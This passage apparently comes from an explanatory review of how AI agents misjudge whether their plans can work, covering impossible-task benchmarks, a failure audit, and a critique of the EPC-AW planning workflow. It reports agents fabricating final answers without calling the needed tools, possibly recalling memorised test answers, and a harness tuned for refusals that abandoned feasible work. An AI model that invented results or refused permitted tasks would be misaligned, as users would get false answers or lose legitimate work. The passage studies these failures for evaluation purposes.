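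*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examines missing tools. Its method, FeasiGen, automatically turns ordinary tasks into impossible ones. Three models first attempt each task with a fixed set of tools, and FeasiGen lists the tools used in each successful run. Suppose one run books a flight using flight search, a calendar and a payment tool, another uses flight search and the payment tool, and a third uses an airline directory and the payment tool. The payment tool is the only one used in all three runs, so FeasiGen removes it.

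This doesn't guarantee that the new task is impossible, because all three models might have used the same tool out of habit when another would have worked. People therefore checked 283 of the 1,036 altered tasks and confirmed that 94.7% of those 283 couldn't be done with the remaining tools.

Cheng and colleagues told each model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. They measured the false continue rate, the share of impossible tasks on which the agent went ahead.

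| System | False continue rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B alone | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 73.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as planner, GPT-5.5 as executor | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.5 as planner, GPT-OSS-120B as executor | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B as planner, GPT-5.5 as executor | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B as planner, GPT-OSS-120B as executor | 2.6% |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of the nine models tested alone, and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest. These rates may make the agents look better than they would in ordinary use, where nobody tells them to check whether the task is possible.

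The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of executor. With GPT-5.5 as executor, the rate ranged from 4.1% to 19.6% across planners, but with GPT-5.5 as planner, it ranged only from 12.6% to 17.5% across executors. We would expect this if the failure lies in judging the task. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a separate planner exposes the gap because it has to list what the task requires before it calls any tool.

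A model that goes ahead isn't always pursuing a hopeless plan. The researchers read 100 of the runs that had continued, and in 91 of them the model had written a final answer without calling any of the required tools. Some models may have remembered answers from public test sets. Others may have made answers up, which is a different fault from wrongly believing that a plan will work.

Impossible tasks also cover only part of planning miscalibration. In the Theranos case, only the first plan was hopeless. An agent could reliably notice a missing payment tool and still choose bad plans for tasks it can do.

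### Include tasks that can be done

An agent that refused every request would have a false continue rate of zero, because the rate counts only impossible tasks. Qwen3.5-122B's drop from 57.8% to 2.6% could therefore mean that it recognized impossible tasks much better as a planner, or that it had become much quicker to refuse any task. To tell which, the test must also include possible tasks as controls.

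Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, built such a test from command-line tasks and simulated retail customer service. They kept the original, feasible tasks and made blocked versions of them. In one blocked version, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. Others had conflicting requirements, or a trap the agent could discover only after starting work.

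They also separated recognizing a problem from acting on it. On 64 blocked command-line tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54. It received full credit in only 26, because full credit also required it to formally abandon the task, give the correct reason and not invent a result. Some of the other 28 runs may have missed only a formal requirement, so the agent may not have knowingly pushed on in all of them. A test of recognition alone would have scored the agent at 84% instead of 41%.

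The software around a model can also make the model's judgment look better than it is. In one check, the harness wrote the notice abandoning the task whenever it detected a blocked state. By a simple count, the system abandoned 53 of the 64 tasks, but the agent wrote none of the notices.

The value of controls became clear when Chen and colleagues tried to improve the agent. They let an automated search rewrite the harness, leaving the model unchanged, and kept whichever version scored best on blocked tasks. The score rose from 42% to 61% on the retail tasks used for the search. On 32 new blocked tasks, the agent got 8 right both before and after the search, and the number of new feasible tasks it solved fell from 19 of 32 to 9.

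A second search rewarded both correct refusals and solved tasks. Its harness correctly handled 10 of the 32 new blocked tasks and solved 19 of the 32 feasible ones. These retail figures come from one run per task, so the difference between 8 and 10 means little, but the fall from 19 to 9 is harder to attribute to chance.

Needless refusals probably explain only part of such losses. On feasible command-line tasks, the harness chosen for refusals alone solved 8 percentage points fewer tasks than the other harness (56% versus 64%), but wrongly abandoned only about 3 points more (about 4% versus 1%). Changing a harness for one purpose can make the agent worse at ordinary work in other ways, so a control should record both whether the agent refused and whether it succeeded.

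An agent's feasibility estimates can also be a poor guide to what it does. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked for the probability that each new retail task was feasible. The two harnesses distinguished feasible tasks from blocked ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.83. Yet the harness that scored 0.86 solved 9 feasible tasks, while the other solved 19.

Traps were the hardest obstacles. The new retail tasks included 11 of them, and the agent did not properly abandon any of the 11 under any of the three harnesses, including the original. Traps are the blocked tasks most like the Theranos search, in that the agent can't see the problem in the request and has to learn it from what its tools return.

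### Audit 100 failures

Someone who runs an agent can combine these tests into a short audit:

1. Before each attempt, save the plan, the agent's stated probability that the plan will work if carried out correctly, and a copy of the starting files, accounts and tools.
2. After a failure, check the task and the test that graded it, and set aside any that were faulty.
3. Compare the log with the plan, and note whether the agent followed it and whether it made any errors.
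4. Restore the starting state and carry out the saved plan with the errors corrected. Repeat this a few times if the results vary.
5. If the plan still fails, have someone who knows the relevant facts decide whether any correct execution could have worked.
6. Audit a random sample of the successes in the same way.

Suppose an agent makes one plan for each of 250 tasks, rates the plans at 85% on average and fails 100 of the tasks. An audit of the failures might look like this:

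| What the log showed | Failures | Plan could work | Plan couldn't work | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan followed, no errors | 45 | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Plan followed, with errors | 30 | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Plan not followed | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Faulty task or test | 5 | – | – | – |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 63 | 5 |

Carrying out every plan correctly would have prevented 27 of the failures. The audit found 63 bad plans, but only 40 of them had clean logs. The logs for the other 23 also showed an execution error or a departure from the plan, which someone reading only the logs would probably have blamed for the failure.

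The 63 bad plans don't yet show that the agent was overconfident, because even a calibrated planner makes some bad plans, and looking only at failures selects for them. The successes matter too, because an agent can succeed by dropping a bad plan.

Suppose the auditor checks 30 of the 150 successes and finds 3 where the saved plan couldn't have worked. That rate suggests that about 135 of the 150 successes had workable plans. Adding the 27 workable plans from the failures gives 162 out of the 240 attempts that the audit could classify, or 67.5%. The agent rated its plans at 85%, so it overestimated them by about 17 points. Comparing the 85% with the agent's raw success rate of 60% would have given a gap of 25 points, but that gap would have counted execution errors and faulty tests as planning errors.

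The estimate is still imprecise, because finding 3 bad plans in 30 successes is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 27%. That puts the overestimate between roughly 12 and 28 points. The auditor has already checked every failure, so narrowing that range requires checking more of the successes.

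## A planning workflow that compares judgments across roles

An audit requires someone who knows the facts, and it finds a bad plan only after the plan has failed. The Epistemic Planning Calibration Agentic Workflow (EPC-AW) is meant to steer an agent away from bad plans before it acts, without an expert or an answer key. Wang and colleagues built it within the framework of AgentFlow, the system that answered the Handel question.

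EPC-AW compares how three copies of one model judge the same candidate plans from different positions. It does not directly check whether a plan can work. The hope is that if a plan looks good from only one position, that judgment probably depends on something that isn't true in general.

### Three roles with different memories

The planner proposes a goal and an action, the executor calls the tool, and the diagnoser judges whether the result fulfilled the plan. All three run on the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with different instructions. They have five tools: a general text generator, a Python interpreter, Google search, Wikipedia search, and a reader that extracts and summarizes web pages.

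The roles share a memory that holds the user's question, a short description of each role and a store of evidence. Evidence enters the store only when the diagnoser decides that a result met its plan, so a search that found nothing useful is not recorded there.

Each role also has a private memory of earlier rounds. The planner keeps the rounds that failed, the diagnoser keeps the rounds that succeeded, and the executor keeps all of them. Each entry records the plan, the result and the diagnoser's verdict. Wang and colleagues give the roles different experience so that their judgments of a new plan can differ.

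The difference in experience is smaller than it sounds. All three private memories are empty in the first round, so the roles differ only in their instructions. After a success, the evidence goes into the shared store, so the planner lacks only the record of how the system got it. The roles differ mainly in their records of failures. After four failed searches in a row, the planner and the executor have identical records of all four, while the diagnoser's private memory is still empty.

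The paper is inconsistent about whether the shared memory includes the history of past rounds. Its formulas exclude the history, but a prose summary in an appendix includes it. The formulas are the better guide for building the system, because sharing the history would remove most of the differences between roles that the method depends on.

### One round

A round goes as follows.

1. The planner reads the shared memory and its own memory, then writes nine candidate plans, which should be different strategies. The temperature, a setting for how random the model's output is, is 0.9 for this step and 0 for all the others.
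2. Each role scores all nine plans from 1 to 5.
3. Each role guesses how the other two would score the plans. To make a guess, the model gets the other role's description but keeps the guessing role's memory. The system averages the two guesses for each plan.
4. The system combines scores and guesses into one number per plan and picks the plan with the highest. This step is Information-consistency-based Plan Selection, or IPS.
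5. The executor fills in the details of the chosen plan, such as the exact search query, and calls the tool.
6. The diagnoser compares the result with the plan. If the result meets the plan, the system extracts evidence from it for the shared store. If it doesn't, the diagnoser marks the round "unsupported".
7. If the planner gave its highest score to a different plan from the one IPS picked, the diagnoser writes a warning, and the system adds it to the planner's memory. This step is Consistency-guided Epistemic State Refinement, or CESR.
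8. The diagnoser decides whether the store holds enough evidence to answer the question. If so, the model writes the answer. If not, a new round starts. After ten rounds the model answers with whatever it has.

Steps 2 and 3 take six model calls, each covering all nine plans. This is consistent with each role using one call for its own scores and another for its guesses. The calls are independent, so they can run in parallel.

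The workflow depends heavily on the diagnoser. If the diagnoser wrongly accepts a page in step 6 as meeting the plan, the error enters the store, and the same model decides in step 8 whether that store is good enough to stop.

### What the roles score

The roles score every plan against this rubric:

| Score | Label | What the rater looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Exceptional feasibility | Fully specified tools and parameters, complete reasoning, nothing left to infer |
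| 4 | Near-perfect feasibility | The right tool and sound reasoning, with small refinements possible |
| 3 | Strong feasibility | A plausible plan in which the reader has to infer some details |
| 2 | Mostly feasible | A relevant plan with ambiguous parameters or unstated assumptions |
| 1 | Weak feasibility | Vague reasoning, or a tool that doesn't suit the goal |

The rubric mostly scores plans on clarity and completeness, but two of its phrases might help a careful rater catch a plan that can't succeed. A 5 requires tools and parameters that are sufficient "in principle" for the goal, and a 2 is for plans that rely on implicit assumptions. But the description of a 5 mentions only the assumptions a reader needs to interpret the plan. The labels are also lopsided, since the middle score means "strong".

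The ratings aren't probabilities, so "calibration" in the workflow's name doesn't have its usual statistical meaning. A builder could easily fix this by also asking, in step 2, for the probability that the action will achieve the goal if carried out correctly. The answers would allow a test of calibration in the usual sense, provided that someone other than the diagnoser judged whether the goal was reached.

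### How IPS picks the winner

For each plan, every role contributes

*s* = log(own score) − log(mean score it guesses for the other two)

and the plan's IPS score is the average of *s* over the three roles. The examples here use natural logarithms, though any base gives the same ranking.

Suppose the planner gives plan A a 5 and predicts that the other roles will too, so it contributes log 5 − log 5 = 0. The executor and the diagnoser each give the plan a 2 and predict an average of 3.5 from the others, so each contributes log 2 − log 3.5, or −0.56. Plan A's IPS score is the average of the three contributions, −0.37. Every role gives plan B a 4 and predicts a 4 from the others, so plan B scores 0 and is chosen. This is how the method should work, since the planner's high rating alone wasn't enough to get plan A chosen.

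Now suppose every role gives plan C a 5 and guesses that the others will too. Plan C's IPS score is 0. Every role gives plan D a 3 but guesses that the others will give it a 2. Plan D's IPS score is log 3 − log 2, or 0.41, so it ranks above plan C, even though every role rates C higher and C's scores are just as steady across roles as D's.

| Plan | Planner (own / guess) | Executor | Diagnoser | IPS score |
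|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 / 5 | 2 / 3.5 | 2 / 3.5 | −0.37 |
| B | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 0 |
| C | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 0 |
| D | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 0.41 |
| E | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 5 / 5 | 0 |

A plan therefore scores well under this formula if the roles rate it higher than they predict the other roles will. This differs from the preference Wang and colleagues describe, which is for plans whose evaluations are stable across roles.

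The two descriptions agree only when all the guesses are right. If every role correctly guesses the average score that the other two give, no plan can have an IPS above 0, and only plans on which all three roles agree can reach 0. IPS then measures stability, but weakly, since scores of 5, 2 and 2 with correct guesses lower a plan's IPS by only 0.07. Those are plan A's scores, and its executor and diagnoser did guess correctly, since the average of 5 and 2 is 3.5. The other 0.3 or so of its penalty came from the planner's wrong guess that the other two would score the plan as highly as it did.

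Correct guesses can also leave good and bad plans tied. A plan that all three roles score 1 gets the same 0 as a plan they all score 5, because the roles agree equally about both. Such ties are likely when scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the paper gives no rule for breaking them. The obvious rule would be to choose the tied plan with the highest average score.

I think Plan E shows the most serious flaw, which comes from how the roles make their guesses.

 

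Suppose an earlier failure gives the planner and the executor a good reason to score plan E 1. Each role guesses the others' scores from its own memory, so these two will probably guess 1 for the others as well, and each contributes log 1 − log 1 = 0. The diagnoser's private memory leaves out failed rounds, so the diagnoser scores the plan 5, guesses 5 for the others and also contributes 0. Plan E gets the same IPS score as plan C, although the roles disagree sharply about plan E.

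Each role's comparison therefore changes the role description but keeps the memory the same. IPS mostly tests whether a plan's score depends on the role description, although it was meant to test whether the score depends on the information.

The logarithm makes the ranking depend on the arbitrary numbering of the scale. A plan that every role scores 2 and expects the others to score 1 gets 0.69, which beats the 0.51 for a plan that every role scores 5 and expects the others to score 3. If the same five descriptions were numbered 6 to 10 instead of 1 to 5, the second plan would win, 0.22 to 0.15.

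This analysis is based on the printed formula, so anyone rebuilding the system should first check whether the code in the public repository that Wang and colleagues name computes the same thing. For example, if the code ignored the sign of each difference and picked the plan with the smallest total, plan D would lose to plan C. A builder who wants stability could also drop the guesses, since the three real scores are already available, and pick the plan with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for the spread. In the table, that would be plan C.

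### The Bayesian truth serum

The log ratio in IPS resembles one from research on surveys. Wang and colleagues took their inspiration from peer prediction, a family of methods for scoring answers that nobody can check. One of these is the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the other respondents will answer it. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the score as

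log(actual share giving this answer ÷ predicted share) + prediction score

The predicted share of an answer is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The prediction score is 0 for a perfect forecast of how the group answers and negative otherwise. If 30% of people give an answer and its predicted share was 20%, each person who gave it earns log(30/20), or about 0.41, for the answer. Plan D also got 0.41 because its actual share was 1.5 times its predicted share.

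Rewarding answers that are more common than the group predicted encourages honesty, because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who holds a view expects it to be more common than people without that view do, so their honest answer seems to them the most likely to exceed the group's prediction. In a large group whose members share the same background assumptions, honesty gives the best expected score as long as the others are honest too.

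*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison to find the correct answer. The researchers asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew the city was large and historic, but the capital is Harrisburg. The paper's rule is to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predict.

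In their illustration, 90% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it weren't. Everyone knows these two figures but not which one applies. If people start out thinking the two cases are equally likely, yes voters will predict a 78% yes vote and no voters will predict 66%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual yes vote is 60%, lower than both predictions. That makes "no" surprisingly popular, and it wins despite being the minority answer.

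Across 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest on the capitals, at 48%. It was only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split, which left few majorities for the rule to overturn.

IPS borrows the comparison but applies it to a different kind of choice. Yes and no are rival answers to one question, and their shares add up to 100%, so if one is more popular than predicted, the other must be less popular than predicted. The nine candidate plans are scored separately, so all of them could do better than expected. A version closer to the 2017 rule would ask many judges whether a particular plan will work and what share of the judges will say yes. It would produce a verdict on each plan but no reason to prefer the plan that most exceeded expectations,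 so Prelec's theory doesn't support ranking plan D above plan C.

Wang and colleagues describe the truth serum as rewarding agreement with peers' predictions. That is roughly right for the prediction score, but the answer itself scores higher when it is more common than peers predicted. This misreading may be why they describe a formula for surprise in terms of stability.

### One model in every role

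The proof behind the surprisingly popular rule assumes an unlimited number of respondents, each with private information that is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed. It also assumes that the respondents know how likely each piece of information would be under each possible answer. EPC-AW instead has three respondents, all of which are the same model.

The loss of independence is the most serious problem. The rule works for the Philadelphia question because a minority knows that Harrisburg is the capital. If a model starts from the false premise that a complete list of the Theranos whistleblowers exists, all three of its roles share that premise, so there is no informed minority to find.

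Different role instructions help only a little. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured how often a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert made mistakes on the same examples when they worked from shared evidence. The advocate's and expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean they always failed together. For the skeptic and the advocate, the correlation was 0.52 overall and fell to 0.29 and 0.38 on two harder datasets. This is a reason to instruct the diagnoser to be a skeptic, since that may add some independent judgment, while an instruction to be an expert adds very little.

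Separate runs of one model also tend to share beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* examined this with Gemma 12b and DeepSeek 3.2.

In that 2026 study, evidence about one run's beliefs usually helped predict the probabilities another run stated about the same case, even when the two had reasoned separately. Evidence from the run that stated them generally predicted them better, so the runs weren't identical.

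The shared evidence store makes the roles even more alike. In a simulation, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) increased the number of reports based on a single piece of evidence. A calculation that treated the reports as independent became increasingly overconfident, while one that accounted for their common source stayed close to calibrated. If the diagnoser lets a false fact into the store, all three roles will use it to judge later plans, so their agreement will not confirm that those judgments are correct.

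The assumption about what respondents know of one another also fails in EPC-AW. A role predicts another role's scores from its own memory, as if the other role had seen the same things, whereas a voter in the Philadelphia example predicts the vote by thinking about what other people may have learned.

Mytsyk and colleagues found evidence that a truth serum can work with a single model. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They sampled many answers to each question from one model, each with a prediction of the other answers, and used the truth serum's score as a training reward. The share of answers the model changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

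In their set-up, every response answered the same prompt with some randomness in the output, so the responses could count as independent samples of the model's judgment. EPC-AW instead uses different prompts and a temperature of 0, so asking a role again should produce much the same score and no new information. Their reduction in sycophancy also disappeared without the prediction score. EPC-AW has no equivalent score, so it never penalizes the planner for guessing a 5 when the diagnoser's actual score is a 2.

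More fundamentally, sycophancy and planning miscalibration are different problems. A sycophantic model's answer differs from its belief, and the truth serum rewards it for reporting the belief. Mytsyk and colleagues state that their theory concerns the model's belief, not the correct answer. In planning miscalibration, the belief itself is wrong, so reporting it honestly doesn't help.

Small groups are also a problem, because the truth serum's guarantees apply to large ones. Other researchers designed a version for small groups that handles yes-or-no answers, but it did not reduce sycophancy when Mytsyk and colleagues tried it.

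Using different models for the three roles would be a more promising change. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) combines answers from different language models using the correlations between them, which it estimates from many questions without knowing the right answers. Its methods beat majority voting in every setting tested. Different models can still make the same mistake, but their errors needn't all come from the same training.

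### Warnings that stay in memory

IPS acts within a single round, so the planner could repeat a misjudgment in the next. To prevent this, CESR has the diagnoser write a short general lesson whenever the planner's top choice differs from the IPS choice. The planner reads that lesson in every later round.

One published example involves ScienceDirect, a website that hosts scientific papers. The planner assumed it could open a particular page there and get primary evidence from it, but the tool returned no usable content. The resulting warning was that when a tool or address fails, the planner should "not assume alternative paths are equally viable without validation" and turn to sources it can reach and verify. The Theranos warning was similar.

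A warning like this is useful because it puts the assumption behind a failed action into words where the planner will see it.

The example doesn't show that IPS can spot a bad plan in advance. In the published algorithm, the executor carries out only the plan that IPS picks. If the system followed the algorithm, IPS itself chose the plan to open the ScienceDirect page, and the planner preferred another plan that never ran. Wang and colleagues don't report the scores or the planner's favorite in this case. The failed page load may have triggered the warning, in which case CESR was doing something closer to ordinary learning from a failed tool call.

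The published formula for writing a warning uses the two plans and the shared memory, none of which would record that a page came back empty. But Wang and colleagues write that CESR needs no extra model calls. This suggests that the diagnoser writes the warning in the same reply as its verdict on the tool's result, with that result in its context. A builder should probably do the same.

Ties can cause false alarms here too. Suppose the planner gives its top score, 5, to three plans, and the software records the first as the planner's top choice. If IPS picks the third, the system records a disagreement, although the planner scored both plans equally. A builder can avoid this by having the system warn only when the planner scored the IPS choice below its own top choice.

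The system has no step for checking or removing a warning. If the planner's preferred option would have worked and the IPS choice fails, the warning still counts against the planner's judgment until the end of the run. Every memory starts empty with a new question, so the planner could make the ScienceDirect mistake again on the next one.

Warnings probably have little influence on which of the nine plans is chosen. The planner uses the same memory to score plans and to guess the other roles' scores, so if a warning lowers both by the same proportion, the planner's contribution to the IPS score doesn't change. Warnings matter more in step 1, when the planner writes the candidates, as in the Theranos case.

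## What the workflow's experiments show

On all six benchmarks, EPC-AW answered more questions correctly than every system Wang and colleagues compared it with. Its average accuracy was 46.3%, against 36.5% for AgentFlow without repair. It is much less clear that the planner became better calibrated, because the experiments measured only whether the final answers were right.

### The main comparison

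Four of the six benchmarks (Bamboogle, 2Wiki, HotpotQA and Musique) consist of questions that require combining several facts. GAIA has open-ended tasks that need web browsing and other tools, and MedQA has multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder-30B for every role in every system, allowed up to ten rounds per question, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the correct one. They ran everything three times and averaged the results.

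The experiments compare EPC-AW with three other systems. No-Repair is AgentFlow with no step for diagnosing or fixing plans. Retry has the agent check each new plan for miscalibration and, if it finds any, rewrite the plan using the diagnosis. Rollback returns the whole system, including its memory, to an earlier step and plans again from there.

| Benchmark | Questions | No-Repair | Retry | Rollback | EPC-AW |
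|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 125 | 48.27% | 51.47% | 52.27% | 58.13% |
| 2Wiki | 200 | 39.00% | 42.83% | 44.83% | 51.83% |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 48.33% | 51.33% | 56.33% | 61.00% |
| Musique | 200 | 9.33% | 10.67% | 14.00% | 17.33% |
| GAIA | 127 | 7.09% | 9.17% | 10.76% | 15.22% |
| MedQA | 300 | 67.11% | 71.00% | 71.56% | 74.11% |
| Average | | 36.52% | 39.41% | 41.63% | 46.27% |

EPC-AW's average accuracy is 9.75 percentage points above No-Repair's and 4.64 above Rollback's. The average gives HotpotQA's 100 questions the same weight as MedQA's 300. If every question counts equally, EPC-AW's lead over No-Repair is 9.3 points, or 98 more correct answers per run of 1,052 questions. On GAIA, the number of tasks solved more than doubled, but only from about 9 to about 19 of 127.

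Agents' scores also vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software repairs. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. The scores still varied at temperature 0, the setting Wang and colleagues used for everything except writing the candidate plans.

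The overall gain is still unlikely to be due to chance. A cautious calculation that treats the three runs as one and the two systems' answers as independent gives a standard error of about 20 answers for the difference. The lead over No-Repair is 98 answers, almost five times the standard error. The lead over Rollback is 46 answers, a little over twice the standard error, and it can be very small on single benchmarks, such as about 8 questions out of 300 on MedQA.

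### Weak baselines

The No-Repair score is surprisingly low. Li and colleagues tested their own untrained AgentFlow, which is supposed to be the same system as No-Repair, on the same six benchmarks. It averaged 47.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model, about 10 points above No-Repair and slightly above EPC-AW's 46.3% with a 30-billion-parameter model.

The search tool may explain much of this. Wang and colleagues replaced AgentFlow's Google search interface with a local program that collects the top ten results through the Chrome browser, because they were concerned that Google's language models were contributing to the interface's answers. They also filtered out pages from Hugging Face, which hosts public test sets, so that agents couldn't look up the answers. Both precautions are sensible, but they make the task harder. The questions also differed somewhat, since Li and colleagues used 100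 each from 2Wiki and Musique instead of 200.

The comparison within the new experiment is still fair if all four systems had the same tools, but the size of the gain may depend on those tools. One of the two published warnings concerns a web page that returned nothing usable, and a system with a weaker search tool will run into more such failures. EPC-AW might therefore help less with a better search tool, but nobody has tested this.

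Retry and Rollback are also re-implementations, which Wang and colleagues built because the methods that inspired them had no public code. These versions only diagnose plans, while the original methods mainly look for errors during execution, so EPC-AW's lead doesn't show that it would beat the originals.

Neither baseline keeps a lasting list of lessons. Retry leaves the memory unchanged, and Rollback deletes the record of everything after the step it returns to. Reflexion, a 2023 method that has an agent write a critique of each failed attempt and read it before trying again, would have been a better comparison. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether EPC-AW's way of choosing plans adds anything beyond ordinary note-taking.

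No independent replication of these results appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

### Other models and fewer candidates

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models on four of the benchmarks (Bamboogle, 2Wiki, HotpotQA and GAIA). These are the average accuracies:

| Model | No-Repair | Retry | Rollback | EPC-AW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 32.6% | 35.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
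| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 35.7% | 38.7% | 41.0% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 37.2% | 39.5% | 42.1% | 48.3% |

The gain over No-Repair is about 11 points for all three models, so it doesn't depend on a quirk of one model. But the evidence for the two added models is probably weaker than for the first. All 32 of their published scores correspond to whole numbers of questions, which would be very unlikely for averages of three runs, so they probably come from single runs. All three models are small by current standards, and a frontier model might make fewer of the mistakes that EPC-AW corrects.

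They also varied the number of candidate plans from one to nine. Accuracy rose most between one and three candidates, and more slowly after that. They conclude that the main benefit comes from having diverse plans to compare.

But going from one candidate to three introduces both a choice between plans and CESR's warnings, and either could have caused the jump. With a single candidate, CESR never writes a warning because the planner's favorite and the IPS choice are always the same plan.

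### Warnings matter more than plan selection

Wang and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing IPS and CESR together, and then CESR alone. In a separate experiment, they replaced IPS with a plain average of the three roles' scores, apparently leaving CESR on.

| Version | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither IPS nor CESR | 45.87% | 40.00% | 51.33% | 10.24% | 36.9% |
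| IPS only | 46.67% | 36.83% | 49.00% | 10.24% | 35.7% |
| Plain average with CESR | 56.27% | 52.33% | 50.67% | 11.55% | 42.7% |
| IPS with CESR (EPC-AW) | 58.13% | 51.83% | 61.00% | 15.22% | 46.5% |

The version with neither part keeps the three roles and their separate memories but scores only about a point higher than No-Repair on these benchmarks, so splitting the memory between roles does little by itself.

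Adding IPS changes accuracy by +0.80 points on Bamboogle, −3.17 on 2Wiki, −2.33 on HotpotQA and 0 on GAIA. These differences are small enough to be noise. If question-answering runs vary as much as the coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, a three-run average on 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 2 points. IPS may slightly help or hurt, but there's no sign that choosing plans this way helps on its own.

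Adding CESR to IPS raises the average by 10.9 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that IPS alone makes planning too conservative, especially where the agent needs to explore, and that CESR turns this caution into useful guidance. They conclude that both parts are essential. This explanation is possible, but they don't report any measure of conservatism, such as how many different searches each version tried.

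The plain average keeps about 60% of EPC-AW's gain over the version with neither part. It does almost as well as IPS on Bamboogle and slightly better on 2Wiki. On HotpotQA, the smallest of the four benchmarks, it does no better than the version with neither part, and this accounts for about two thirds of IPS's overall lead over averaging. Wang and colleagues' explanation for the HotpotQA and GAIA results is that the roles disagree more on these tasks, so an average hides conflicts that IPS takes into account, but they publish no figures on disagreement.

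The IPS formula can rank one plan above another that all three roles rate higher, so it is a little surprising that it beats a plain average. It does so possibly because it triggers more warnings, which appear when the top-ranked plan differs from the planner's favorite. The planner's own score makes up a third of the plain average, so the plan with the highest average will often be the planner's favorite. The IPS ranking is much less closely tied to the planner's choice. If it were random, and the planner had one clear favorite among nine plans, it would trigger a warning in about eight rounds out of nine. A count of the warnings in each version would help to check this explanation, but the paper doesn't give one.

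No version used warnings without plan selection, although the other results make that comparison necessary. The published results are consistent with two possibilities. If the effects of the two parts simply add up, warnings alone would score about 47.7%, slightly better than the full system. If both parts are essential, as Wang and colleagues believe, warnings alone would score about 36.9%.

### What else could explain the gain

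Having more candidate plans isn't enough to improve results. A planner that writes nine plans has more chances to include a good one, but the IPS-only version also had nine candidates and gained nothing.

The extra plans may have included good ones that a poor judge failed to select. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 candidate answers to competition mathematics problems. On one problem set, a single model acting as judge picked the right answer 30.0% of the time, worse than taking the most common answer (36.7%). Choosing by agreement among several different models was right 56.7% of the time.

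Having one model judge three times doesn't solve this, because its errors overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten different judges, and calculated that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for *n* judges with an error correlation of *ρ* is

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

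If the errors of EPC-AW's three roles had a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for copies of one model, the three roles would provide about as much information as 1.15 independent judges. That would explain why IPS alone had so little effect. It would also suggest that CESR helps mainly by improving the candidates, since the planner receives the warnings before writing any candidates.

Wang and colleagues estimate that EPC-AW uses about twice as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They don't publish token counts, and the true ratio could be higher. An ordinary round has three main model calls, for planning, execution and diagnosis. IPS adds six, each of which has to reread the memory, and Wang and colleagues say this rereading uses most of the tokens. But IPS doesn't increase the tokens spent on summarizing web pages, which would lower the ratio.

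The six extra model calls add little time to each round because they can run at the same time. A model call took about 3 seconds, compared with about 80 for a Google search and about 40 for a Wikipedia search.

Extra tokens can make a complicated system look better than it is. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single models with teams of agents under the same limit on thinking tokens. With a limit of 2,000, a single Qwen3-30B model answered 27.1% of a hard subset of Musique correctly, while five kinds of team scored between 22.4% and 23.4%. None of these systems used tools, so the result may not carry over to agents that search the web. The teams became more competitive when the researchers corrupted much of the text the model had to work from, so a workflow like EPC-AW might have a real advantage when its memory fills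 with misleading search results.

The ablation is evidence that extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain. IPS accounts for nearly all of the extra model calls, but it brought no gain without CESR, which adds no calls. However, all the systems could stop before their shared ten-round limit, and the warnings may have led EPC-AW to keep searching for longer. Li and colleagues found that AgentFlow became more accurate when they raised its limit from three rounds to ten, so some of EPC-AW's gain may come from extra rounds. The EPC-AW paper doesn't report how many rounds each system used.

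CESR may work by reminding the planner of a lesson, whether or not the disagreement that triggers the reminder is informative. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that reminders can help without plan selection. A second model watched an agent's work, kept notes and occasionally inserted a reminder, such as a forgotten requirement or a command that had already failed. With Claude Opus 4.6 writing the reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on simulated customer service.

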